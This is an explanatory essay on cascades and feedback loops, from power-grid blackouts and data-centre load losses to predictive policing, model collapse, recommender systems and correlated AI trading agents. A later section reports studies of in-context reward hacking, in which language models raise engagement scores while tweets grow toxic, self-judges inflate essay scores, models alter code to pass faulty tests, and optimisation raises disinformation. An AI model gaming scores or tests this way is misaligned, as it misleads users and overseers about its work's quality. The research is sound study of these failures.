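When a line or generator in a power grid disconnects itself to avoid damage, the others have to take on its share of the load and may then have to disconnect too. The power shifts onto the remaining lines at close to the speed of light, without the messages that spread trouble through computer networks.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes how a grid has to balance supply and demand. Grids store little electricity, so power stations must produce it at the moment customers use it. The generators in a region turn in step, which gives an alternating current of 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe. This *frequency* falls as the generators slow down if customers draw more power than is being supplied, and rises if customers draw less. A large change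 in either direction makes the turbines vibrate, which can damage their blades.

An overhead power line gets hotter as it carries more current, and the heat makes it expand and sag. If it sags too close to a tree, the current can jump across and start a fire.

Devices called *relays* measure conditions on lines and generators and disconnect the equipment when a reading passes a set limit. This protects the equipment but doesn't reduce demand for power, so the remaining lines and generators have to make up the difference. The main automatic remedy is *load shedding*, which cuts off blocks of customers when the frequency drops very low so that the rest can keep their power.

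### How spare capacity stops a cascade

Suppose four identical lines supply a city, and each can carry 100 megawatts (MW). If the city draws 300 MW, each line carries 75 MW. When one line fails, the other three carry 100 MW each, exactly their limit, and nobody loses power. If the city draws 304 MW, the same failure leaves the other three with 101.3 MW each. One of them disconnects, the last two get 152 MW each, and they disconnect as well, which blacks out the whole city.

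With n identical lines of capacity C, the grid can lose any one of them safely if

total flow ≤ (n − 1) × C

Four lines can therefore run at up to 75 per cent of their capacity, and ten lines at up to 90 per cent. Real lines differ, and current divides among all the available paths according to how strongly each opposes it. The line that picks up the most extra power after a failure may have the least room for it. Operators mostly control the flow by changing how much each generator produces, because they can't redirect it with a valve.

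North American operators follow the same principle, which they call the *N-1 criterion*. The grid must always be able to survive the loss of its most important line or generator. After such a loss, operators have 30 minutes to make the grid safe against the next one. In the example, they would have to cut the flow on the three remaining lines from 300 MW to 200 MW, perhaps by starting generators inside the city. A second failure before they finished would black out the city.

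### Branching ratios from outage records

Ian Dobson and colleagues have fitted branching processes to utilities' records to estimate how line outages spread. An analyst can group outages that occur close together in time into a cascade, then use the shorter gaps within it to divide it into generations. Suppose the records show 1,000 initial outages, 250 in the next generation, 70 in the one after and then none. Of the 1,320 outages, 320 came after the initial ones, so the branching ratio is 320/1,320, or about 0.24.

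*Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015) applies this approach to public outage data from the Bonneville Power Administration, an American federal agency. It presents the approach as a complement to detailed models of particular mechanisms, and argues that an approximate model of cascading is better than leaving cascades out. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) tracks several kinds of event at once. Its method can estimate, for instance, how much customer demand a cascade will cut off from the number of line outages.

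An estimate of this kind averages over years of mostly uneventful days. In the four-line example, the first failure leads to no others at 300 MW and to three others at 304 MW. The branching ratio can therefore be far above 1 on a hot afternoon when several lines are already out of service, even if the average is low.

### North America, 14 August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut off an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand in eight American states and Ontario. It began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy did not know for most of the afternoon that its grid was in danger.

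At 1:31 p.m. a 597 MW generating unit near Cleveland shut down, and FirstEnergy had to import more power to replace it. Shortly after 2:14 the software that warned its operators of changes on the grid stopped working, and it had no alarm for its own failure. The rest of the system kept collecting valid measurements, but the operators had no reason to search through the many screens needed to spot a problem. The main computer running the alarms failed at 2:41 and its backup at 2:54. An automatic message alerted the company's computer staff, who worked on the fault, but for over an hour nobody in the control room realised that anything was wrong.

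At 2:32 a neighbouring utility phoned FirstEnergy about a line that had briefly disconnected, but the operators had no record of it. They relied on outdated readings and discounted what outsiders told them. The regional coordinator, MISO, should have provided a second check, but the program it used to assess the state of the grid had been effectively out of service since 12:15. An analyst had corrected the original error but forgotten to switch the program's automatic schedule back on before going to lunch.

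FirstEnergy lost a major line at 3:05, after which its grid no longer met the N-1 criterion. The Task Force's simulations show that if the generator near Cleveland had still been available, no line would have exceeded its emergency limit at that point. Two more major lines failed within the hour, and the smaller lines beneath them became overloaded and began to fail. By about 3:46, the only way to prevent the blackout may have been to disconnect 1,500 to 2,500 MW of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron. Nobody disconnected it, though doing so may already have been too late to prevent the blackout.

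The fast phase began when the Sammis–Star line disconnected, nearly two hours after the alarms failed.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:05:57 | The Sammis–Star line in Ohio disconnects |
| 4:08:59 to 4:09:07 | More major lines in Ohio disconnect |
| 4:10:36 to 4:10:38.6 | Lines and generators in Michigan disconnect, and Ohio separates from Pennsylvania |
| 4:10:39 to 4:10:44 | Western Pennsylvania separates from New York |
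| 4:10:45 | The Northeast separates from the rest of the eastern grid |
| 4:10:46 to 4:12 | The Northeast breaks up into several electrical islands |

NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids, concluded in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* that the existing protection and controls could hardly have stopped the cascade after 4:05:57. The Northeast separated from the rest of the grid less than five minutes later. The operators' best chance had come earlier, while there was still time to act, but they did not know they needed to. MISO's program was fully working again at 4:04, two minutes before the Sammis–Star line disconnected.

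The blackout affected only about a tenth of the eastern grid's demand. The Task Force concluded that people could have prevented it, and its first recommendation was to make reliability rules mandatory. Until then, NERC had relied on voluntary compliance and peer pressure.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power within about 90 seconds because the voltage rose too high. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by ENTSO-E, Europe's association of grid operators, calls the event the first of its kind on the European system.

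The voltage depends on *reactive power*, energy that passes back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields around its equipment. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A long line supplies reactive power when it is lightly loaded and absorbs it when heavily loaded, so the voltage tends to rise when less power flows through the line.

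POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises the expert panel's final report on the blackout. In the half hour before the collapse, power twice began to swing back and forth, first mainly within Spain and Portugal and then across Europe. Operators calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but both measures lightened the load on the lines and raised the voltage. When the voltage was low during the swings, operators had disconnected some *shunt reactors*, devices that absorb reactive power. They had to reconnect these by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use.

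The voltage then began to rise. Large Spanish wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage, so they absorbed less just when more absorption was needed to limit the rise. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) gives the timing of the disconnections that followed.

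| Time (p.m.) | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
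| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects | |

Each group of plants had been absorbing reactive power and sending current through the lines, both of which held the voltage down. When a group disconnected, the voltage rose and pushed other plants past their limits. The three groups together produced 2,010 MW, about 8 per cent of the 25,638 MW of demand that Digital Substation reports Spain lost. The second disconnection came nineteen seconds after the first, but the third came only about one second after the second, too soon for an operator to have switched on a reactor by hand.

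The grid had almost no room for voltage to rise safely. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts at times, while Portugal's limit was 420. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, so mass disconnection could begin while the grid was still at its permitted limit. The panel found that some plants disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and that some did so instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Several large conventional generators also absorbed less reactive power than they should have, and the rules gave them no financial reason to absorb more.

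Load shedding worked as designed but did not help. It is meant for a shortage of generation, which lowers the frequency. Here the frequency fell only after high voltage had disconnected the generators. Cutting off customers also reduces the flow through the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further.

A larger reserve of equipment able to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The panel therefore recommended automatic control of shunt reactors, wind and solar plants that respond to the voltage, and a 420-kilovolt limit in Spain, but compliance is voluntary. After such events, people often suggest keeping more heavy spinning generators running because their momentum slows any change in frequency, but the panel's simulations indicate that this would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with Europe.

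Some of the first minute remains unexplained. About 208 MW of smaller wind and solar units reduced their output or disconnected for unknown reasons, and operators could not observe most rooftop solar systems. Data from two manufacturers suggest that high voltage disconnected many of these systems. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the investigating panel had significant difficulty getting good data from several Spanish companies. The panel named no single root cause and had no mandate to decide who was liable.

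### Why a grid takes so long to restart

Restoring power does not undo the harm a blackout has already done, whereas exchanges could cancel the most extreme trades of the 2010 Flash Crash. The 2003 blackout cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion, and Canada lost 18.9 million hours of work. The 2025 blackout disrupted trains, traffic signals and telecommunications across Spain and Portugal.

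Restarting a grid is slow because many power stations need electricity to start. Operators begin with *black-start* generators, which can start without outside power, and use them to build small islands of working grid. Each time they reconnect customers, they need enough generation to match the added demand, or the island may collapse. They must synchronize the islands before joining them.

In Spain, attempts to restart the grid from local power stations failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, which had to wait for power from neighbouring areas. Some black-start units were hard to start, solar plants that operators could not control upset the balance of small isolated sections of the grid, and phone systems at local network companies and power stations failed. France and Morocco supplied power. Portugal's grid was fully working again at 12:22 a.m. and Spain's main network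 at about 4 a.m. Restoration in Spain took about 600 times as long as the collapse. After the 2003 blackout, some parts of the United States waited four days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

Without relays, the damage could be worse. A generator that disconnects in time can restart once the grid is ready, but one with broken turbine blades needs repairs first. The panel therefore asked operators to check that the relays' settings match what the grid needs, rather than recommending that the relays be removed. The right settings keep equipment connected through brief spikes it can withstand.

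### Data centres that leave the grid together

Customers can also disconnect themselves to protect their equipment. On 10 July 2024, data centres in Virginia suddenly stopped drawing about 1,500 MW from the grid. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* traces the event to a faulty part on a single transmission line. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to reconnect the line, producing six faults in 82 seconds. Each fault lowered the voltage nearby for no more than 66 milliseconds.

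Data centres have batteries that take over during such dips, and many switch back to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But some also count the dips, and after three within a minute they typically move to backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand immediately left the grid and did not return for hours. Repeatedly trying to reconnect a line makes sense because many faults are brief, and so does protecting computers from an unreliable supply, but the combination caused one broken part to disconnect as much demand as a large city uses.

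The grid coped easily. The frequency rose only to 60.047 cycles a second, and operators brought the voltage back to normal by disconnecting equipment that had been supporting it. The data centres reacted to the same dips rather than to one another, so the event was not much of a cascade. This is *correlated behaviour*, in which many systems do the same thing at the same time because they share a design, data or signals. An article in POWER Magazine blames companies for copying the same designs from site to site, and *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) explores a scenario in which AI agents trading electricity show similar herding.

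In a larger event in Virginia two years later, the first loss of demand did cause another. According to PJM, which runs the grid there, a line failed at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026 and data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The loss of their demand raised the voltage, and a second group drawing 1,099 MW disconnected in response. The two figures total slightly more than the net drop of about 3,800 MW that PJM recorded.

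Each megawatt in the first wave thus led to about 0.37 MW in the second, and PJM describes no third wave. This gain is well below 1, but it could be higher after a larger first wave, because data centres disconnect at particular voltages and many more of them could pass their limits at once. PJM brought supply and demand back within the required range in nine minutes.

#### What NERC has required since 2024

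NERC has mostly issued advice so far, because data centres have not been subject to its standards. Its strongest step was a Level 3 alert in May 2026. Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026) says it was the third such alert in NERC's 58-year history. The alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), set out seven actions for transmission companies and grid operators, including studying how much data-centre demand one fault could remove, testing new sites before they open, and installing recorders to capture how sites react to faults.

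NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes these as actions that companies "must implement", but the alert only required companies to acknowledge it and report by 3 August what they had done.

On 16 July 2026, six days before the larger Virginia event, the federal energy regulator, FERC, ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards by the end of the year. Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the proposed standards passed their final ballot in October. They would cover sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November.

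This first set of standards will not specify which dips in voltage a data centre must ride through without disconnecting. PJM expects NERC to add that requirement in 2027. In the meantime, PJM has asked FERC to approve its own ride-through rules, which The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* describes as a response to the July event.

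## Learning systems that train on the results of their own decisions

A learning system adjusts itself to fit past data, and its operators usually retrain it as new data arrive. If its decisions affect which data arrive, each version learns partly from the results of the previous version's decisions. For example, a lender never finds out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. Most of these loops take days or years per cycle, whereas trouble in a power grid can spread in seconds. People have plenty of time to intervene, but they may not notice a problem because the usual test compares the model's predictions with data that the model helped to produce.

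### Patrols that find crime where they look

Some police forces use software to predict where crime will happen, and send patrols there. Crimes that officers discover on patrol go into the record, which the software uses to choose the next patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this loop with a simple model. One officer covers two districts, A and B, and an urn holds one ball for each crime on record, red for A and black for B. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

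Suppose crime is equally common in both districts and each starts with one crime on record. The table shows one possible run, omitting days when the officer finds nothing.

| Crime found | Chance that it is in A | District | Record afterwards (A to B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50% | A | 2 to 1 |
| 2nd | 67% | A | 3 to 1 |
| 3rd | 75% | B | 3 to 2 |
| 4th | 60% | A | 4 to 2 |
| 5th | 67% | A | 5 to 2 |
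| 6th | 71% | A | 6 to 2 |

The record now has three times as much crime in A as in B, so the officer will go to A on three days out of four, although the districts are identical. Such a run is not unusual. After six crimes the record can be anything from 7 to 1 in A's favour to 7 to 1 in B's, and all seven results are equally likely. The two most lopsided results come up 29 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent if the officer had chosen districts by tossing a coin.

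Each new crime adds one ball to the urn. As the urn fills, each ball changes the shares less, and the patrols settle into a fixed split. If each district starts with one crime, every final split is equally likely, and there is a one in five chance that one district ends up with more than 90 per cent of the patrols. With equal crime, the loop has a gain of exactly 1, which means that on average it neither enlarges an imbalance nor corrects it.

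When crime rates differ even slightly, the loop runs away. If the officer finds a crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B, B eventually gets all the patrols. With ten crimes on record in each district and one visit a day, however, B's share takes roughly 800 years to reach two-thirds, leaving chance aside. Old records slow the shift, but crime-prediction software usually gives them less weight. If each recorded crime has a 1 per cent chance of being dropped each day, the ratio of B's record to A's doubles about every two years, and after ten years B gets about 97 per cent of the patrols.

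Ensign and colleagues also applied the version of the model with disappearing balls to estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. For the two districts with the most recorded incidents, dividing patrols in proportion to crime would have sent 56.7 per cent to the first, but the model eventually sent all of them there. Including crimes reported by residents reduces the error, because those reports don't depend on where officers are. If reports count as much as officers' discoveries, the researchers' formula sends about 60 per cent of patrols to the first district.

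They then simulated PredPol, a commercial program that predicts crime with the same kind of aftershock model that Filimonov and Sornette fitted to price changes. The share of patrols it sent to each area varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right level. The problem remained even when the data included many reports from residents.

The researchers' correction is to discard some of what the patrols find. If the officer goes to A on 90 per cent of days, the program ignores 90 per cent of the crimes discovered in A and 10 per cent of those discovered in B. In the urn model, an officer who finds a crime draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the two drawn balls differ in colour. If p is A's share of the balls, and λ is the chance of finding a crime on a visit, the daily chance of a new ball is

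for A: p × λ(A) × (1 − p)

for B: (1 − p) × λ(B) × p

Both lines contain the same factor, p(1 − p), so new records build up in proportion to the true crime rates, whatever the current split. If those rates are equal, a record of 6 to 2 drifts back towards equality. The correction only filters the incoming data, so a police force could apply it without changing the software. In the simulations, it brought both the urn model and PredPol close to the right split, though PredPol's predictions remained noisy.

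This evidence comes from simulations that assume officers record and residents report crime in proportion to how much occurs. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime, which might stop their correction from working. A police force could also have such a loop for years without noticing, because its records would show patrols finding crime where the software predicted it.

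### Predictions that change what they predict

In the urn model, patrols change what the police record but not how much crime there is. Some predictions, however, change the outcome they are meant to predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call these predictions *performative* in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast of light traffic on a road can make itself less accurate, because drivers crowd onto that road.

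Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining. Write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that arise while people use the model with those settings. Retraining chooses the settings that would have worked best on the latest data:

θ(t + 1) = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θ(t))

The *loss* is a score for how bad a prediction was. Retraining settles down if it reaches a model that is already the best one for the data it gives rise to. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this happens if the loss is a smooth, bowl-shaped function of the settings and

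ε × β / γ < 1

Here ε is how far the data shift when the settings change by one unit, β is how strongly a change in the data or the settings can alter the slope of the loss, and γ is how steeply the sides of the bowl curve upwards. The data must therefore react weakly to changes in the model compared with how firmly they determine the best settings. The left-hand side is an upper limit on the loop's gain. If it is 0.5, each retraining at least halves the distance to the final model.

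If the condition fails, retraining may never settle, but the model's predictions don't necessarily grow without limit. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 1 when the prediction is below a half and 0 otherwise. A model that predicts 0 produces an outcome of 1, so retraining makes it predict 1. That produces an outcome of 0, and the cycle repeats. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a modified procedure, which chooses at random among the successive models, becomes stable without any assumption about how the data respond to the predictions.

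A stable model can still do harm. The bank's model might correctly predict many defaults that high interest rates helped cause, and an accuracy check would not reveal the harm.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) argues that retraining can settle even when predictions strongly affect outcomes. Suppose a video's quality alone earns it 2 minutes of viewing, and each predicted minute adds b minutes because the platform displays the video more prominently. If b, the gain, is 0.5, the predictions settle at 4 minutes, and if it is 1.2, they grow without limit. Engineers often add a penalty for large predictions, which divides each new prediction, and therefore the gain, by 1 + δ, where δ is the penalty's strength. With δ at 1, the gain of 1.2 falls to 0.6 and the predictions settle at 2.5 minutes.

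### Language models trained on their own output

A *language model* is a program that generates text by predicting what comes next. It learns to do this mostly from text on the web, which now includes a lot of text that earlier models wrote. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Nature, 2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues warned that training on such text could lead to *model collapse*, in which successive models lose the variety of the original data.

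Rare material disappears first. If one sentence in a hundred mentions a certain disease, a random sample of 100 sentences has a 37 per cent chance of containing no mention of it. A model trained only on a sample with no mention would contain no information about the disease, and neither would a later model trained only on its output.

In the paper that made model collapse famous, Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on the output of the one before. Asked to continue a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The models' error on real text rose, then levelled off at 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's, according to Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) in *Position*. Shumailov and colleagues also reported evidence of a remedy. When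 each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested that remedy more fully. They trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. In some series, each model's output replaced the previous training data, and the error rose with every generation. In others, they added the output to the earlier data, and the error stayed level or fell. Adding data also makes the training set larger, so they tried replacing the old data with an equally large amount of new output, and the models still got worse, but more slowly.

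They also analysed a much simpler statistical model, in which each generation adds some error. If each generation's data replace the previous generation's, the total error after ten generations is ten times the error after one. If the data accumulate, the nth generation adds at most 1/n² as much error as the first, so the total after ten is at most 1.55 times the first generation's error and never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times that error. Accumulation worked less well for a model that generated pictures of faces. Its error kept rising slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

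*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion, that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share of the training data shrinks towards zero. Much of this dispute is about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising. Synthetic data could likewise make every generation somewhat worse than a model trained only on real data, without making each generation worse than the last.

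Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic decline, since developers don't delete the original data each time they train a model. Schaeffer was also a lead author of the 2024 experiments on accumulation, so the two papers are not independent. Xie and Hu (2026) are more worried. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, they write that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and that a collapsed model can hardly recover. The countermeasures they list include keeping enough real data in each round and putting hidden marks in generated text so that it can be filtered out.

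In Hardt's theory, this loop also has a gain, λ, which is the fraction of each new training set that comes from the latest model. If the rest is fresh human text, each round multiplies the gap between the model and human text by λ. Even at 90 per cent model output, the gap halves in about seven rounds. The gap closes much more slowly if all the old data is kept. If 10 per cent of each addition is human text, the total number of rounds eventually has to grow about a thousandfold for the gap to halve again. These results assume unlimited data, so they leave out the sampling errors that make rare material disappear.

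Research up to 2026 therefore gives little reason to expect a general breakdown as long as developers keep real data and continue adding to it. Researchers don't yet know how much rare material models will lose. Schaeffer and colleagues consider this loss a real threat. Developers could easily miss it because a model's average score can hold steady while its performance on unusual cases gets worse.

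### Higher scores with growing side effects

A language model can also be part of a feedback loop without retraining, if it receives the results of its earlier outputs and tries again. In 2024 Alexander Pan and colleagues had GPT-4 repeatedly revise tweets to get more engagement, and the tweets became more toxic. This is called *in-context reward hacking*, in which the model raises the score it was told to raise while its output gets worse in ways the score does not measure.

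In *LCO*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the tweet task with four models, using another language model to estimate engagement. They also gave the models simulated tasks with software tools, where unsafe behaviour could mean leaking private data or losing money.

| Model | Tweet runs in which toxicity rose | Tool tasks with unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 32% |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 22% |
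| Qwen2.5-72B | 69% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85% | 33% |

Random fluctuation alone would raise toxicity in about half the runs, so the effect is weak for GPT-3.5 and clear for the other three models. The effect is also avoidable. When Wan and colleagues had GPT-4 write safety rules for the task before choosing among several candidate tweets, toxicity rose in only 37 per cent of runs, and estimated engagement still increased.

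The score a system uses to improve its output can become unreliable. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), Pan, He and colleagues had one language model act as both author and judge while revising college application essays five times. With GPT-3.5, the judge rated the revised essays much higher than human readers did, and the human ratings fell in the last round. A copy of the judge that saw each essay on its own gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between judge and human scores was also not statistically significant when author and judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts. The researchers suspect that a shared history leads the author and judge to make the same mistakes about what makes an essay good. GPT-4's scores were less inflated, and human ratings of its later drafts improved.

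All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones may behave differently, but the later evidence comes from other tasks. *COBALT* (2026) had models revise computer code using feedback from tests that were deliberately wrong. Even the latest models in the study often changed their code to satisfy the faulty tests. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), optimising models to win over simulated social media users raised engagement by 7.5 per cent and disinformation by 188.6 per cent, despite instructions to stay truthful. Simulated audiences may reward different things from real ones, so the same process could produce more or less disinformation on a real platform.

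### Recommendation systems

Recommendation systems choose which videos, posts or products to show each person, based largely on what that person has clicked on before. People can click only on what they see, so a slight early preference may lead the system to show more of the same material, which then gets more clicks and narrows the selection further. If the material also changes people's opinions, the loop could make those opinions more extreme.

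Recommender systems readily polarise opinions in simulations. In *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018), recommendations polarised opinions, and the system gained more clicks when opinions were extreme. A company that maximised clicks could cause polarisation without intending to. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) found that simulated opinions moved to the extremes when the system ignored diversity, and that mixing in varied content narrowed the gap between groups.

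The outcome depends on whether recommendations change people's opinions or only the system's estimate of their interests. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) simulated both cases. In the first, opinions polarised. In the second, new clicks gradually corrected the system's early mistakes. Hardt likewise proves that a ranking can come to reflect quality even if display position accounts for 90 per cent of clicks and quality for only 10 per cent. The proof assumes that each item's quality stays fixed and that every item still appears at least occasionally. If recommendations change what people like, there may be no fixed quality for the ranking to reflect.

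Field studies differ on how strong the loop is. *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (2022) cites research in which viewers of extreme political videos were likely to enter an "ideological bubble" within a few clicks, and shoppers on a real retail site saw a shrinking range of products. These patterns fit the proposed loop, but people with strong existing tastes would also keep choosing similar items.

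An experiment can separate the two explanations by changing the recommendations for some users and not others. During the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues (2023) switched a random group of Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one. Over three months, these users spent less time on the platforms, but their political polarisation did not change significantly. This is evidence against a strong, fast effect on individual users. The experiment could have missed a loop that takes years or one that works by changing what everyone else posts.

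## AI agents that share markets, models and messages

An *AI agent* is a language model connected to software that lets it act, observe the result and act again. A trading agent might read prices and news, then place an order. Older trading programs follow narrower rules and mostly belong to specialist firms, but anyone with a suitable brokerage account can now run an agent. Thousands of customers may run agents that use the same few models and read the same news, so the same error can lead many agents to place identical orders.

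Strategies designed by people have overlapped in this way before. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) recount in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* that one or more large quantitative funds sold shares in a hurry in August 2007, and losses spread to similar funds with no formal connection to them.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviews 15 published designs for trading agents. All 15 read past prices, 14 read news, and 12, as published, used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. Using a wider range of models may help less than it seems. The paper cites a comparison of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had made them.

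They also cite a prediction-market study in which ten AI forecasters were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. If n forecasters make errors of the same typical size, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, then

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When the correlation ρ is about 0.68, ten forecasters count as 1.4 independent ones, and a thousand would still count as fewer than 1.5. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about groups of agents. In its model, a shared language model creates a risk that adding more agents cannot reduce.

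### How widely agents trade

The broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts for trading by AI agents by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena. In July it had announced that all its American customers could let agents trade options. Professional firms appear more cautious. Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in *Agents of change* in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

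Some larger figures cover more than trading by AI agents. A Cambridge survey cited in Banking Exchange's *Bank of England warns AI agents could need new rules* found that 52 per cent of finance firms already used agentic AI, but this figure was not limited to trading. The European Central Bank (ECB), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), attributes 60 to 70 per cent of share trading in major markets to algorithms based on machine learning. Most of the systems included in that figure are not language models that read the news and decide what to buy.

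The Bank of England publicly expressed more concern as agents spread. In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, asked whether AI trading could threaten financial stability. In October 2025 he told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time, according to the journalist Les Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In April 2026 Breeden told a parliamentary committee that the Bank was testing for herding by AI agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

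In the June speech, Breeden said that agents responding alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress. Breeden mentioned a meltdown only when asking whether markets need a way to limit or stop all trading if faulty models cause one, though Wang and Saxena describe the speech as a warning that agents could cause a market meltdown. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that by November, Hall was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity.

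### How three models traded on false news

As part of the FARSIGHT project, Wang and Saxena tested what agents might do in such conditions. They first gave three language models 300 shares and asked for a single order to buy, sell or hold. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The 108 situations covered three large companies and nine recent price changes, from a 6 per cent fall to a 6 per cent rise. The shares were either newly bought or already 3 per cent down. Half the situations included an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts. Each model responded to every situation three times.

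The researchers then replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. The first was a fake press release that cut the value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. The others were the false Associated Press tweet of 2013, a fake tweet in the name of the drug maker Eli Lilly, and a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon. The table shows how often each model decided to sell.

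| False news | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation into the company's accounts | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press tweet, 2013 | almost never | 99% | 96% |
| Eli Lilly tweet, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |
| Pentagon explosion, 2023 | almost never | 99% | 90% |

When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole holding. Luna's replies to the Associated Press and Pentagon hoaxes usually included a caution that the news needed confirmation, but its replies to the Emulex press release did not.

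For the Associated Press test, the researchers had changed "Barack Obama" to "the President". With the original name, Gemini sold only 28 per cent of the time, and in most of its other replies it mentioned the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax. Gemini had probably recognised the event from its training data. Tests that use famous hoaxes can therefore make a model look better at spotting false news than it is.

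The models differed more when given only a price change. Luna never traded. After a 6 per cent fall, DeepSeek sold in eight of nine cases if the holding was already down. After a fall, Gemini bought in up to six of nine cases when the shares were newly bought, but sold in up to three of nine when the holding was down.

### From one headline to a crash

The next step was a simulated market for a single share with a constant true value of $100. Simulated *value traders* buy 80 shares a second for every dollar by which the price is below $100. If others sell at a steady rate, the price falls until the value traders are buying at the same rate:

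fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second / 80

According to the formula, selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, should lower the price by about $2.50. In the simulation, the price fell 2.6 per cent. The researchers also simulated a crash like that of 2010 by selling 220,000 shares over five minutes. The price fell 9.2 per cent, compared with $9.17 from the formula.

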